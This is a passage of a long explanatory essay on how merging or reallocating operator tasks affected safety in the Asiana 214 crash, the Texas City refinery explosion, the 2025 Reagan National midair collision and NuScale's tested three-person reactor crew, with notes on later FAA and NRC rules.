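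There is good evidence that the trainee's mistake was more than a personal lapse. Other Asiana pilots and instructors had similar misunderstandings. In a 2012 study cited by one of the investigators, 60% of pilots said it took them about three months of flying regular services to feel comfortable with their understanding of the automatic flight system. The trainee had completed eight flights on the 777.

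Confusing design was only part of the explanation. An Asiana ground instructor said he had warned students, including this trainee, that the autothrottle would not always activate automatically. The approach was also in trouble before the last mode change. Boeing's test pilots later tried it in a simulator from about five miles out and could not stabilise it by 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's descent-rate limits. The crew should have abandoned the landing whatever the autothrottle was doing. The mode change made continuing far more dangerous because it removed the automatic speed control they were counting on.

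### What regulators and designers have changed

By 2014, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had issued guidance encouraging more manual flying and had added training requirements for US airlines. Asiana added straight-in visual approaches to its training syllabus. These changes give pilots more practice, but even a pilot who is good at holding speed by hand needs to know when to take over speed control from the automation.

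Some regulators had concerns about the autothrottle before the crash. Aviation Week's *FAA 'Strongly Encouraged' Autothrottle Change* reports that in 2011 the FAA encouraged Boeing to make the wake-up feature work in all modes on the 787, a newer airliner. After the NTSB's findings, Boeing warned that any design change could have unintended consequences, according to AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings*.

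According to the FAA (2022), Boeing's software update for the 777 gave the autothrottle more authority to intervene and made the low-speed alert go off earlier. The update also introduced a fault. In one incident, a pilot pushed the levers forward by hand to start a go-around while the autothrottle was in its idle mode. The autothrottle should have disconnected, but it stayed on and returned the levers to idle when the pilot let go. On Flight 214, the pilots hadn't noticed that the autothrottle had stopped controlling airspeed, whereas here it stayed in control when a pilot tried to take over. Designers have to prevent both failures, and a stronger safeguard against the first can make the second more likely.

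Boeing wrote another version to fix this, and the FAA (2024) made it mandatory in a final rule, the first time it had required 777 operators to install the improved low-speed protection. The rule covers 353 US-registered aircraft and gives operators 36 months, until April 2027, almost 14 years after the crash. One difficulty is that older computers cannot run the new software. The FAA estimated that about 100 aircraft might need replacement hardware, at up to $762,500 each.

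The Boeing 787 had a similar problem, and an update that improved its low-speed protection also introduced an autothrottle fault. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2023), the FAA warned that crews flying with older software might believe the aircraft had low-speed protection that it lacked. Boeing asked the FAA to remove this passage and other references to deficient low-speed protection, arguing that an earlier update had already made the improvements. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024), the FAA kept the low-speed problem among its reasons for the directive because no rule had yet required operators to fix it, and gave them six months to install the corrected software.

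Stronger protection and earlier alerts should help a crew that has misunderstood the modes, but they do little to make the modes easier to understand. The NTSB had asked for less complex designs as well as better training. Regulators were still dealing with related problems in 2025. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) required new autopilot and flight director software on some 777s after a faulty guidance signal made one aircraft descend too fast. The FAA was concerned that a crew could disconnect the autopilot and then keep following the flight director's misleading guidance.

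In November 2025, the FAA also proposed replacing control panels on some 787s because the selected altitude could change by itself, according to PolicyRisk's *Boeing 787's Control Panel Goes Rogue, FAA Steps In* (2025). On Flight 214, the selected altitude turned the trainee's intended descent into a climb, but he had set it himself. A crew with one of these panels might have to work out why the aircraft was heading for an altitude that nobody had chosen.

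## Two control positions merged into one: Texas City 2005 and Reagan National 2025

On Flight 214, software returned a task to a pilot instantly. People can also reallocate tasks slowly, without software, by merging two jobs into one. Managers did this at an oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, before an explosion killed 15 workers there in 2005. Supervisors did it in the control tower at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport before two aircraft collided nearby in 2025, killing 67 people. Investigators recorded in detail how each merger came about and how busy the person in the merged job was at the time of the accident.

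### How two board operators became one

In a refinery, a board operator runs process units from a computerised control panel, while outside operators work the valves and pumps by hand. Texas City once had two board operators for its aromatics unit and its isomerisation unit, which raises the octane of petrol. By 2005, one board operator ran both units and a third, which removes sulphur from naphtha.

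The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) traced the history of this job in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). In 1994, the refinery's owner, Amoco, compared its staffing with an industry benchmark and concluded that cutting staff by 18% at Texas City and another refinery would save $22 million to $33 million, and that a 31% cut would save up to $61 million. A consultants' study described the result as a lean crew for normal operations, with nobody extra to cover peaks such as emergency shutdowns. Two years later, staff told Amoco they worried that a minimum crew could not manage the kinds of upset the refinery had already experienced.

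BP merged with Amoco in 1999 and cut fixed costs by nearly 25%. As part of the cuts, managers combined the two board operator jobs. They carried out a "management of change" review, a formal check of the hazards a proposed change might create. The reviewers recommended adding a board operator for critical transitions during startups and shutdowns.

A second review, in 2001, covered the plan to add the new sulphur-removal unit to the same operator's duties. It recommended two board operators for any planned startup or shutdown, including those of the new unit. The operator's workload grew in 2003, according to the slides for the CSB's *Investigation of the March 23, 2005, Explosion and Fire* (2007).

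Managers never applied the two-operator recommendation to the part of the isomerisation unit that was starting up on the day of the explosion. The written procedure called for a second board operator only at certain points, such as when operators first fed the unit's reactors. In November 2004, an experienced supervisor told managers by email that running all three units safely took two people, particularly during upsets.

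BP's assessors watched the work and estimated that running the three units took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift when all of them were running steadily, which left an hour and a half for anything unusual. CSB investigators cited research in which workload more than doubled during upsets. If each unit took a third of the routine work, and the work on just one of them doubled, the operator would have had 14 hours of work in a 12-hour shift. This is only an illustration, because part of the isomerisation unit was not yet running that morning, but it shows how little extra work the operator could take on.

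Startups were also when the operator was most likely to need spare time. In 1996, Amoco analysed 15 years of its operations and found that incidents were ten times as likely during startups as during normal running.

### What the operator could see

The startup on 23 March 2005 involved a 170-foot tower that separated lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. In normal operation, only about the bottom six and a half feet contained liquid. The level gauge covered a five-foot span near the bottom and could not measure levels above about nine feet.

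The night crew began filling the tower at about 2 a.m. and stopped when the gauge read 99%, but the liquid had already reached 13 feet. One high-level alarm went off, but a second, independent alarm failed, and nobody noticed. The operator who had filled the tower worked from a small control room near the equipment and left about an hour before the end of the shift. The day board operator, in the central control room, learned little from the night board operator, who had not done the filling. The logbook had only one line about it.

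The day crew resumed the startup at 9:51 a.m. The board operator believed he had been told not to send the heavy product to storage, so he kept the tower's outlet valve closed. The lead operator thought his instruction had been about the light product. Liquid was now entering the tower and almost certainly none was leaving.

The CSB later calculated the true levels in the tower, which the table compares with the gauge readings.

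| Time | Level on the gauge (feet) | Actual level (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 | 67 |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 | 98 |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 | 140 |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 | 158 |

The gauge wrongly showed the level dropping steadily. The operator believed it because he expected the level to drop as the tower heated up, as it usually did. The second alarm did not sound, which he took as further confirmation. A glass window in the side of the tower should have let an outside operator check the level by eye, but it had been too dirty to read for several years.

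The flow readings were a better clue. By 10:10 a.m., about 20,000 barrels a day were flowing into the unit. A faulty meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day flowing out, so even with that error, the readings implied that around four-fifths of the liquid was staying in the unit. But the two figures were on different screens, and the control system did not calculate the difference. The operator would have had to think of comparing them while also running two other units.

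At 12:41 p.m., the pressure in the tower rose. The crew thought that the bottom of the tower was overheating, as it had in earlier startups, so they released some pressure and turned down the furnace. The board operator also began opening the outlet valve, and liquid started to flow out at 12:59. Draining the tower was the right thing to do, but it made matters worse for a time because the hot liquid flowing out passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in. The contents of the tower expanded and spilled over the top at 1:14.

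Relief valves sent the overflow into a drum with a tall stack open to the air. The drum filled, and flammable liquid shot out of the stack. The operators heard about this by radio and closed the furnace's fuel valve five seconds before the 1:20 explosion. The 15 people who died were contract workers in or near trailers the company had placed close to the unit.

The board operator had the valve controls in front of him, permission to use them, and about three hours in which he could still have prevented the overflow. But he did not have an accurate picture of the tower, and his workload made him less likely to find the error by himself.

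### Whether a second operator would have helped

A second board operator would have had the same false level reading and the same failed alarm, but could have concentrated on the startup, compared the flow in with the flow out, and asked why the outlet was closed. The CSB concluded that the unit was understaffed for a startup. That seems right, although nobody can know whether one more person would have prevented the explosion.

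The refinery had suitable people for the control panel, but they were doing other work. The lead operator had more than nine years of experience, mostly as a board operator, but was organising contractors, looking for a replacement part and training two new operators. Two experienced technicians who usually worked with the unit were helping with another one. The supervisor who knew the unit left at 10:47 a.m. because of a family emergency, and the remaining supervisor had little experience with it and was busy elsewhere. Assigning any one of the experienced operators to the control panel would have brought the startup closer to what the reviews had recommended.

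Several other failures contributed to the accident:

- **Fatigue.** The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and generally slept five or six hours a night.
- **Training.** The refinery cut its central training staff from 28 to 8 between 1998 and 2004, according to the CSB slides, and had no simulator on which operators could practise unusual situations.
- **Maintenance.** Workers had reported the faulty level gauge before the startup, but supervisors decided there was too little time to repair it.
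- **Communication.** Managers at a morning meeting understood that the startup would not go ahead because the storage tanks were full, but nobody told the operators.

Departing from the procedure had also become normal for the crew. In most of the previous 19 startups, operators had filled the tower above the range of the gauge. No one had investigated those startups, so the board operator had little reason to think that a high level was dangerous.

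US process safety rules required companies to review changes to equipment and procedures, but not changes to staffing. The CSB recommended closing this gap, which British staffing guidance had already addressed. Managers at Texas City had nevertheless reviewed the staffing changes and received good advice, but nothing stopped a startup from going ahead without the second operator.

The startup procedure included a step to confirm that there were enough staff, which a trainee initialled on a supervisor's instructions. The check would have been more useful if it had named the two people who were supposed to be at the panel, because anyone could then have seen that one was missing.

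### Two positions in the control tower

At Reagan National, the local controller handles aircraft taking off and landing. The helicopter controller handles helicopters crossing the surrounding airspace, many on routes along the Potomac River. The operations supervisor, who runs the shift, can combine the two positions under one controller.

The tower's rule on combining the positions weakened over time. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), Brian Soper, who led the air traffic control group in the NTSB's investigation, traced the rule's wording from "must be open" in 2016 to "must normally be decombined" in 2023 and "should normally be decombined" in 2024. He found that the softer wording led staff to interpret the policy in different ways.

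In its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB notes that the 2016 and 2020 versions of the rule also let the facility manager or a supervisor approve combining the positions. The 2020 version called for a separate helicopter controller only until 8 p.m. on weekdays. The 2024 version was worded more weakly but extended the normal hours to 9:30 p.m., so it covered the time of the collision, about 8:48 p.m. on a Wednesday, while the 2020 version did not.

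The tower also stopped keeping a record of these decisions. In June 2023, managers removed the requirement to log when a supervisor combined or separated the positions. A year later, they removed the requirement to log the reason, a rule they had introduced only in January 2023. As a result, investigators could not find out why a supervisor had combined the positions on the day of the collision.

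Investigators worked out that one controller at a time had been covering both positions since 3:40 p.m., more than five hours before the collision. The positions had been separate for only about 1 hour and 20 minutes that day. The evening supervisor, who had not made the original decision, told investigators that combining the positions was "standard" and that he saw no need to separate them.

Some controllers said that combining the positions let one person build a fuller picture of the traffic without having to coordinate with a colleague. Others preferred separate positions because they provided another pair of eyes, reduced radio congestion and made a sudden influx of helicopters easier to handle. Both views could be correct at different times, since one person might understand six aircraft better than two people would but be unable to keep track of twelve.

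### The last twenty minutes

On 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines Flight 5342 was approaching the airport from Wichita with 64 people on board. A US Army Black Hawk helicopter with a crew of three was flying south along the river at night. The same local controller was handling both, along with the other traffic in the table.

| Minutes before the collision | Aircraft on the controller's frequencies | Helicopters among them |
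|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 3 |
| 13 | 10 | 5 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 10 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 5 |

The controller later said he had begun to feel "a little overwhelmed" about 10 to 15 minutes before the collision. He considered asking for a separate helicopter controller, but then a helicopter left the area. He said he would have asked if two more helicopters had arrived. This was a poor threshold because most of the later increase in traffic came from aeroplanes. Between seven minutes and one and a half minutes before the collision, the total number of aircraft rose by half, while the number of helicopters rose by one.

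The supervisor did not step in. He recalled the tower handling one helicopter at a time in the hour before the collision, although the records show between three and five in the last 20 minutes. He had been working in the tower for more than four hours, including more than two as supervisor. Under their labour agreement, controllers should not have to work more than two hours without a break, but the agreement did not cover supervisors. The NTSB concluded that he was probably less alert because of the long stint and complacency.

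About five minutes before the collision, the controller asked the crew of Flight 5342 to use a different runway because he needed more space between arriving aircraft so that others could take off. The crew agreed. The new approach curved across the river, towards the helicopter route.

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, but poor radio reception cut out the word "circling", which meant that the jet was about to turn. The crew replied that they could see the jet and asked to use visual separation, which would make them responsible for keeping clear of it. Several aircraft were lined up in the dark to the south, and the crew may have been looking at the wrong one.

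The controller approved the request and turned to other work. In the last two minutes, he and aircraft crews made 29 radio transmissions. He cleared one aircraft for immediate takeoff, told another to keep rolling along the runway, and dealt with two more helicopters. He meant to tell the crew of Flight 5342 about the Black Hawk but did not.

A conflict alert came on in the tower 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart. The controller finished an exchange with another helicopter and responded about six seconds after the alert, which was fairly quick. According to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy cited research in which expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect various abnormal events.

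The controller asked the Black Hawk crew whether they could see the jet, and three seconds later told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button during the instruction, blocking part of it. The crew again said they had the aircraft in sight.

FAA rules called for the controller to issue a safety alert at this point, telling a crew where the other aircraft was and, if possible, what to do immediately, such as turn or climb. Neither crew got one. NTSB chair Homendy suggested that asking a short question took less mental effort than composing an alert under such time pressure. She also described a problem with the system that alerts controllers to conflicts, which presented minor and serious ones in the same way. Its alerts could be heard during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the previous half-hour, and researchers estimate that 81% to 87% of alerts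 are nuisance alerts.

An assistant controller was supposed to support the controller by watching for conflicts, but was writing down what the helicopters were doing. Merging the two main positions had increased the assistant's workload too, because the assistant then had to monitor both radio frequencies.

### How much the merger contributed

The NTSB rejected a shortage of controllers as the explanation. The tower had fewer staff than its target, but enough were on duty that night. Three certified controllers and one in training were on break, and the supervisor agreed that he had enough people to separate the positions if he had needed to.

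The board concluded that the positions should have been separate, given the amount and complexity of the traffic. With separate positions, the local controller would have had seven aeroplanes to handle 90 seconds before the collision, and the helicopter controller would have had the five helicopters. The investigators thought the Black Hawk crew might then have received an earlier and more useful warning. This is uncertain, because a separate helicopter controller could also have accepted the crew's statement that they could see the jet, as controllers at this airport routinely did.

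The merger was one cause among several. The NTSB's probable cause statement, on its page *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, first listed the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path. The NTSB also blamed the FAA for failing to review the route and act on warnings, and the air traffic system for relying too heavily on visual separation. The helicopter crew failed to keep clear of the jet. They were also flying above the route's maximum altitude, partly because the Army had not made sure that pilots understood the possible errors in their altimeters.

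Another cause was the tower team's loss of situation awareness under the workload of the combined positions. The route was probably the more important cause, because it left so little room for error. A working group of tower staff had proposed moving or removing it after a near-collision in the same place in 2013, but the FAA did neither. Still, the two causes are hard to separate, because a dangerous route makes it more important to have someone with time to watch it.

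Katherine Wilson, who led the investigation's work on controllers' performance, noted in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) that the tower's procedures gave supervisors no tool for assessing risk as conditions changed. The 2024 rule listed seven things to consider before combining the positions, including the weather, staffing and helicopter traffic, but gave no traffic level above which they should stay separate. A supervisor could consider all seven and still have no clear point at which to separate the positions.

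### What the NTSB asked for and what the FAA has done

The NTSB made 33 new recommendations to the FAA. One would require every tower to log when and why a supervisor combines another position with local control. Others would limit how long supervisors can work without a break, give them a tool for assessing risk, and make the most serious conflict alerts stand out.

Homendy argued that supervisors are more likely to think about the risks if they have to write down a reason. This is plausible, but the tower's history suggests that a logging rule is not enough. Before the tower dropped the requirement, outside reviewers found cases in which staff combined or separated the positions without making the required entry. A log also records the decision to combine two positions, whereas the problem that evening was that nobody reconsidered a decision from the afternoon. Making each combination expire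 after an hour unless the supervisor renewed it would deal with this more directly.

The FAA made some changes before the NTSB published its report. In February 2025, it reduced the standard arrival rate in good weather from 36 aircraft an hour to 30 for the runway direction in use that night. In 2023, the regional approach control facility had asked for a cut to 32, but a tower manager told investigators that district management had called the request "too political". The FAA also announced in December 2025 that it would replace its separate safety management systems with one for the whole agency.

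In October 2025, the FAA also began limited use of time-based flow management software, or metering, for Reagan National. The software schedules aircraft to reach a given point at set times, so that they arrive at more even intervals. The regional facility had had the system for at least ten years, and its controllers had trained on it, but the FAA had never switched it on for Reagan National, citing budget constraints and other priorities. The agency expected to finish the rollout by March 2026.

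Metering moves part of the work of spacing aircraft from the tower to people and software that handle the traffic earlier. It would probably have helped on the night of the collision, when the controller moved Flight 5342 to the other runway because arriving aircraft were too close together. Of the 16 aircraft that arrived between 8:15 p.m. and the collision, nine had less than the agreed four miles of spacing. But metering schedules arrivals, so it would not have spaced out the helicopters.

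In September 2026, the FAA launched an AI tool for planning traffic in advance, with an assurance that controllers would keep final authority. The controller at Reagan National also had the authority to turn either aircraft until they collided, but he was too busy to notice the danger early enough. Whether a planning tool leaves controllers better able to intervene depends largely on how it changes their workload and how supervisors respond.

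If a tool of this kind makes traffic smoother, a supervisor might reasonably decide that one controller can usually cope, and combine positions more often. That controller would then be more likely to be overloaded if something such as a storm or several unscheduled helicopters disrupted the plan. The FAA could check whether towers combine positions more often after they start using the tool, but only if towers log when they do so, both before and after.

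### Jobs designed for an ordinary day

At both sites, one person could do the merged job most of the time. The mergers were hard to question partly because every uneventful shift made the second person seem unnecessary.

Average workload is the wrong measure for a job that includes stepping in during emergencies. BP's estimate for steady running at Texas City left an hour and a half of each shift free, and a staffing program that used this estimate might fill that time with more work. To protect the operator's ability to intervene, the program would need data on how much work a startup or an upset creates and how often two units might need attention at once. An organisation can measure this before merging two jobs, as NuScale did when it tested a smaller control-room crew for its reactor.

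The two mergers became permanent in different ways. BP's managers made a formal change in 1999 and added to it later. Each time, a review identified the condition under which one operator would not be enough, but the managers left most of that condition out of the procedures. At the tower, separate positions were still the norm under the rule, but combining them had become so routine that the supervisor considered it standard. He inherited the arrangement from a colleague and needed a reason only to change it.

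The two sites would also have needed different triggers for bringing back the second person. A refinery startup is planned, so managers could have blocked it until two named operators were at the panel. The tower had much less notice, because traffic rose from eight aircraft to twelve in under six minutes. A controller returning from a break would have needed time to reach the tower cab and learn where each aircraft was, so by the time the workload was clearly too high, it was probably too late to share it.

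The tower therefore needed to separate the positions before the controller was overloaded. It had good opportunities to do so when the evening rush began at about 8 p.m. and when traffic first reached a peak of ten aircraft, 13 minutes before the collision. A limit on the total number of aircraft would have caught that peak without relying on a busy controller to ask for help or a tired supervisor to notice. Software could count the aircraft, alert the supervisor and log every merger. It could also merge positions far more often than people do, in which case the limits would have to be in place before anyone switched it on.

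## Testing a smaller control-room crew before approving it: the NuScale reactor

NuScale Power, an Oregon company that designs small nuclear reactors, wanted to run up to 12 reactors from one control room with three licensed operators. The standard US rule would have required as many as 12 operators. Before the NRC accepted the smaller crew in 2021, NuScale tested two three-person crews in a simulator on some of the hardest shifts its engineers could devise. As at Texas City, people rather than software divided up the work, but NuScale tested the arrangement before any plant depended on it.

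NuScale (2021) published the staffing plan together with the NRC's evaluation and NuScale's answers to the NRC's questions. The company withheld some passages as commercially confidential, but outsiders can still check how the test worked and much of what the test left out.

### A staffing rule written for large reactors

The rule dates from the years after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, in which a reactor core partly melted in March 1979. Studies of the accident concluded that shift crews needed to get better at recognising and diagnosing abnormal events. According to the NRC's *Task HF1 Staffing and Qualifications*, the agency published its notice on licensed operator staffing in July 1983.

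The rule, section 50.54(m) of the federal nuclear regulations, sets the minimum number of licensed operators on site, in the control room and at the controls. Reactor operators may work the controls, and senior reactor operators may also direct others. The rule's staffing table covers at most two reactors run from one control room. A separate clause requires a licensed operator at the controls for each fuelled reactor, which would have put 12 people at the controls of a full NuScale plant, probably with little to do most of the time.

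The NRC's staff had foreseen this problem by 2011 and planned to handle it through exemptions until the agency wrote new rules. To get an exemption, a plant has to show that its staffing would protect the public about as well as the standard rule does. The NRC's guidance relies partly on a staffing plan validation, a test in which the proposed crew works through difficult conditions in a simulator.

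Three Mile Island also led to a new job, the shift technical advisor. From January 1980, each plant had to have one on duty. The advisor needed a science or engineering degree or the equivalent, and advised the shift supervisor but did not work the controls or give orders. The NRC's *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (2021) explains that the agency meant this requirement to last only until operators had better training and control rooms had better displays. The agency never specified how much better the training and displays had to be. In 1985 it allowed plants to combine the job with a senior operator's, but in 2021 every operating US power reactor still had an advisor on shift.

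### From six operators to three

In 2015, NuScale proposed a crew of six: a shift manager, a control room supervisor, a technical advisor and three reactor operators. Two such crews passed a simulator test in August 2016. Encouraged by the results, NuScale tried a crew of three in May 2019. One person served as both shift manager and supervisor, two worked at the controls, and there was no technical advisor. The final plan required one of the two at the controls to hold a senior licence, so that the supervisor could leave the room.

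NuScale's main argument was that its operators would rarely have to do anything quickly. In the accidents the design must withstand, automatic and passive systems put each reactor in a safe state and keep it there for at least 72 hours without human action. Only two operator actions were important, and one person could do either from the control room. Both were for much rarer accidents in which several safety systems fail. In the most urgent case NuScale analysed for the 2016 test, operators had about 90 minutes to add water to a reactor's containment.

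NuScale argued that adding operators would not make either action more likely to succeed, since one person was enough. This is convincing for carrying out the actions, but a larger crew might also notice that a colleague had misread the situation. Catching such mistakes was much of the reason for having a technical advisor.

The other argument concerned the displays. In most existing control rooms, the advisor checks critical safety functions by gathering readings from several instruments. NuScale's software checks these functions continuously, displays their status for every reactor and links any problem to the relevant procedure. One operator's main job is to watch all 12 reactors, so the others can concentrate on particular tasks.

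### How the test worked

NuScale started with three kinds of events that it expected to create the most work for a crew: accidents that required one of the two important actions, disturbances affecting several reactors, and failures of automation. For the first set of events, a computer then picked at random from a list of high-workload tasks in an earlier analysis. The designers built scenarios around these events, aiming to cover 70% of the conditions that NRC guidance suggests sampling.

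The random draw was a useful precaution, because designers who choose every event themselves may avoid the ones their crew would handle badly. It was only partial, since the designers filled in the details afterwards.

The company wrote new scenarios for the three-person crews because it had already circulated the 2016 ones. In the first, the crew could not prevent damage to a reactor core. The second combined a serious accident at one reactor with problems at another. In the third, an event affected every reactor, and the crew had to work through manual shutdown procedures for all of them. The scenarios included automation failures, unlike those in the nuclear simulator study in which the procedure system kept working.

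Each of the two crews ran all three scenarios, for a total of six runs. The participants had spent 260 hours in the classroom and 120 in the simulator for an earlier test of the whole control room, and they prepared for another 34 hours for this one. Only 3 of the 20 events in the test had come up in their practice scenarios.

NuScale timed the crews' tasks and stopped at set points to measure their situation awareness by asking them about the state of the plant. At the same points, participants rated their workload from 0 to 100 on a NASA questionnaire that covers mental demand and frustration, among other factors. Observers, including one who had not worked on the design, watched the crews, and the crews reviewed their own performance afterwards.

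To pass, a crew had to complete the required tasks within set times and meet the other criteria for each scenario. High workload ratings led to further questions, and the company weighed the ratings alongside the other evidence. The NRC also treated task performance as the main criterion, but it considered situation awareness and workload as well. Workload mattered because an overloaded crew has little capacity left to handle further complications.

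Both crews passed every scenario. The only task left unfinished was an administrative one with no time limit, which a crew had put aside to deal with a reactor. Situation awareness scores averaged 97%, and none was below 90%. Workload ratings were mostly low.

| Role | Average workload | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator 1 | 21 | 15 | 28 |
| Reactor operator 2 | 13 | 10 | 15 |
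| Control room supervisor | 18 | 11 | 25 |

One supervisor gave the highest single rating, an 80 for frustration, in the scenario the crew could not win. Both supervisors said they found the scenario very stressful.

### How much six runs can show

Six passes are limited evidence of reliability. A crew that failed one in ten scenarios of this difficulty would still pass all six about 53% of the time if the runs were independent (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). The runs were not fully independent, because the same two crews did all of them. The task times are more reassuring, because the crews finished the required tasks with time to spare, whereas the number of passes would have been the same if they had only just met each limit.

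NuScale originally wrote that the workload in its scenarios "bounds the anticipated workload conditions", meaning that no real shift should be harder. When the NRC asked how it knew this, the company changed the wording to say that the scenarios were representative of the highest-workload conditions operators might face. Three scenarios could better support this more modest claim.

As a warm-up, the three-person crews ran the scenarios that the six-person crews had faced in 2016, which allowed a rough comparison of the two crew sizes. The smaller crews completed all the timed tasks within the limits, their workload was similar, and average situation awareness was 93% for both sizes of crew. This suggests that the three people NuScale removed had not been doing much of the work. But the smaller crews were using an improved version of the control room and probably had more simulator training.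 The old scenario files were also on a company drive where participants could have found them, though neither NuScale nor the NRC thought they had.

### The argument over the technical advisor

After removing duplicates and splitting some tasks, NuScale had 27 of the technical advisor's duties left to reassign. Seventeen were oversight duties that the control room supervisor already shared. Eight concerned the emergency plan, and the other two were routine notifications that a busy crew could delay.

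NRC staff agreed that the displays, better operator training and a second senior operator could together replace the advisor. They also decided that nobody on shift needed an engineering degree, because the crew would have time to call an engineer if something happened that their training and procedures did not cover.

A list of tasks is a poor way to judge the advisor's job, which was to provide a second, independent view of how the crew was responding. On a list, one of two people watching the same response looks redundant. The second senior operator in NuScale's crew has the training to advise but also works at the controls, and so may share any mistaken idea the crew has about what is happening.

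Dennis Bley, a member of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, made this objection in *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor*. Bley thought the staff had dealt well with education and workload but had not addressed independent observation. In the US nuclear navy, Bley had read many incident reports in which senior officers who were only watching gave a hint that helped the crew regain control. When those officers took over, things often went badly.

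Bley also cited a Halden experiment that put the advisor at the supervisor's desk, at the next desk, or in a separate room with displays. When the advisor sat at either desk in the control room, researchers saw groupthink, in which a group overlooks information that conflicts with its shared view. They did not see it when the advisor was in a separate room. Crews preferred to have the advisor with them, but the supervisor then often used the advisor as an extra operator.

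An advisor can lose independence without any formal change to the job if a busy supervisor keeps handing them small tasks. Most people who may have to intervene need to be near the controls, but an advisor who only has to notice what others have missed may do better at a distance.

The NRC's staff gave the experiment little weight because the groupthink had caused no harm. Bley replied that this was luck, and compared the staff's reasoning to that of managers before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, who took partly eroded seals as evidence of a safety margin because the seals had not completely failed. Bley's reply is persuasive, since a handful of simulator runs would probably miss a problem that only occasionally has serious consequences.

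Even so, Bley supported dropping the advisor at NuScale plants. Operators there learn to shut down any reactor that becomes confusing and let it cool passively, which removes the distraction. This is a good safeguard when a crew knows it is confused. It helps less if the crew is confidently wrong, although passive cooling should give them much longer to discover the mistake. Bley opposed treating the decision as a precedent for plants without these features.

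The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *NuScale Topical Report* (2021) also backed the three-person crew, but recommended adding an independent engineer during the first startup and until operators had gained experience with several reactors. The committee warned that operators could become overconfident in the computer displays and wanted training to include confusing partial failures as well as complete ones.

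### What the test left out

All three operators were in the control room when each scenario began, but the plan allows one to be elsewhere on the site. It also allows the crew to fall below three for up to two hours if someone is unexpectedly absent. NuScale told the NRC that starting with an operator outside would mainly have tested communication. The NRC accepted this because the two people who must always be in the room could carry out either important action. That is a reasonable argument about reactor safety, but it doesn't show how two people would cope with an event affecting all 12 reactors. A few more runs with one operator missing would have given some indication of this.

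The test also depended on what other people at the plant were doing. While watching recordings, the NRC's staff noticed that in some runs the supervisor spent a lot of time on the phone while the operators were busy. At the NRC's request, NuScale listed its assumptions about who would take work off the crew:

- A separate team would direct refuelling.
- A work control centre would help during busy periods.
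- Another member of staff would handle calls to outside agencies in an emergency.
- The operators would have no firefighting or emergency medical duties.

An applicant must assess any departure from these assumptions before using the plan. The reactor must also need no operator action in the standard accidents and only the two simple actions in rarer ones, and the control room must keep the main display features. The NRC (2021) replied to the advisory committee that its staff would check these conditions when a plant applied for an exemption.

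Writing down such conditions is useful because a later change could undermine the test without changing the number of operators. Managers at Texas City made this kind of change when they added a third unit to one operator's job. A rostering program could have a similar effect if it moved the person who answers the phones to another building at night. To prevent this, the program would need to include the test's assumptions as fixed limits.

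The reactor can change too. The simulator modelled reactors producing 50 megawatts each, and by 2020 NuScale was already planning a 60-megawatt version. The NRC thought its conditions would identify any new operator actions the 60-megawatt version required. NRC staff later separately evaluated the human factors of another NuScale design, the US460.

Loss of skill is harder to test in advance. The participants had just completed hundreds of hours of training and knew something was about to go wrong, while operators at a working plant might go years without a real emergency. Regular simulator training should slow the loss of skill, but the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* noted a lack of operating experience with small modular reactors, so there was little evidence on how much training would be enough.

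The best remedy is probably to repeat the test after the plant opens. Crews that have run the plant for several years could face a new scenario partway through an ordinary simulator session, without warning and with one person out of the room. An organisation that tests an AI agent's work assignments before using them would need to repeat its tests for a similar reason.

### US rules in late 2026

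The NRC now has a second way to license reactors, called Part 53. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that a 2019 law directed the agency to write it by the end of 2027. Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026 and is optional, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. A company that uses the older rules still needs an exemption to run a smaller crew.

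The Breakthrough Institute's *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process* had argued that designers should be able to show that their own staffing is safe without seeking exemptions from rules meant for large reactors. Part 53 largely allows this. According to NRC guidance, applicants use human factors analyses and assessments to determine a safe level of staffing, which K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes as a way to customise the number of licensed operators.

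The regulation, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (eCFR, 2026), also requires applicants to state how they divide safety functions between people, automation and the plant's physical features. They must explain how the crew will get engineering help in all plant conditions from someone who knows the plant and has a relevant degree or a professional engineer's licence. The regulation is stricter about qualifications than the NuScale decision, but it does not restore the independent observer that Bley wanted. The help is for situations that operators' procedures or training do not cover, and an operator who has misread a situation may not realise that help is needed.

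Part 53 divides plants into two classes according to whether their safety depends on human action. The eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026) sets the criteria for plants whose safety does not. These plants must meet the safety limits without human intervention, credible human errors must not be able to disable the features that protect them, and no important human actions may be needed as an extra layer of defence. NuScale's tested design had two important human actions, so it might not qualify, depending on whether the NRC considered them necessary as that extra layer.

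Plants in this class have their own category of licensed operator, with separate licensing requirements. Part 53 lets designers remove people from the safety case altogether, but it still requires designs in both classes to let licensed operators shut down the reactor immediately "from their location".

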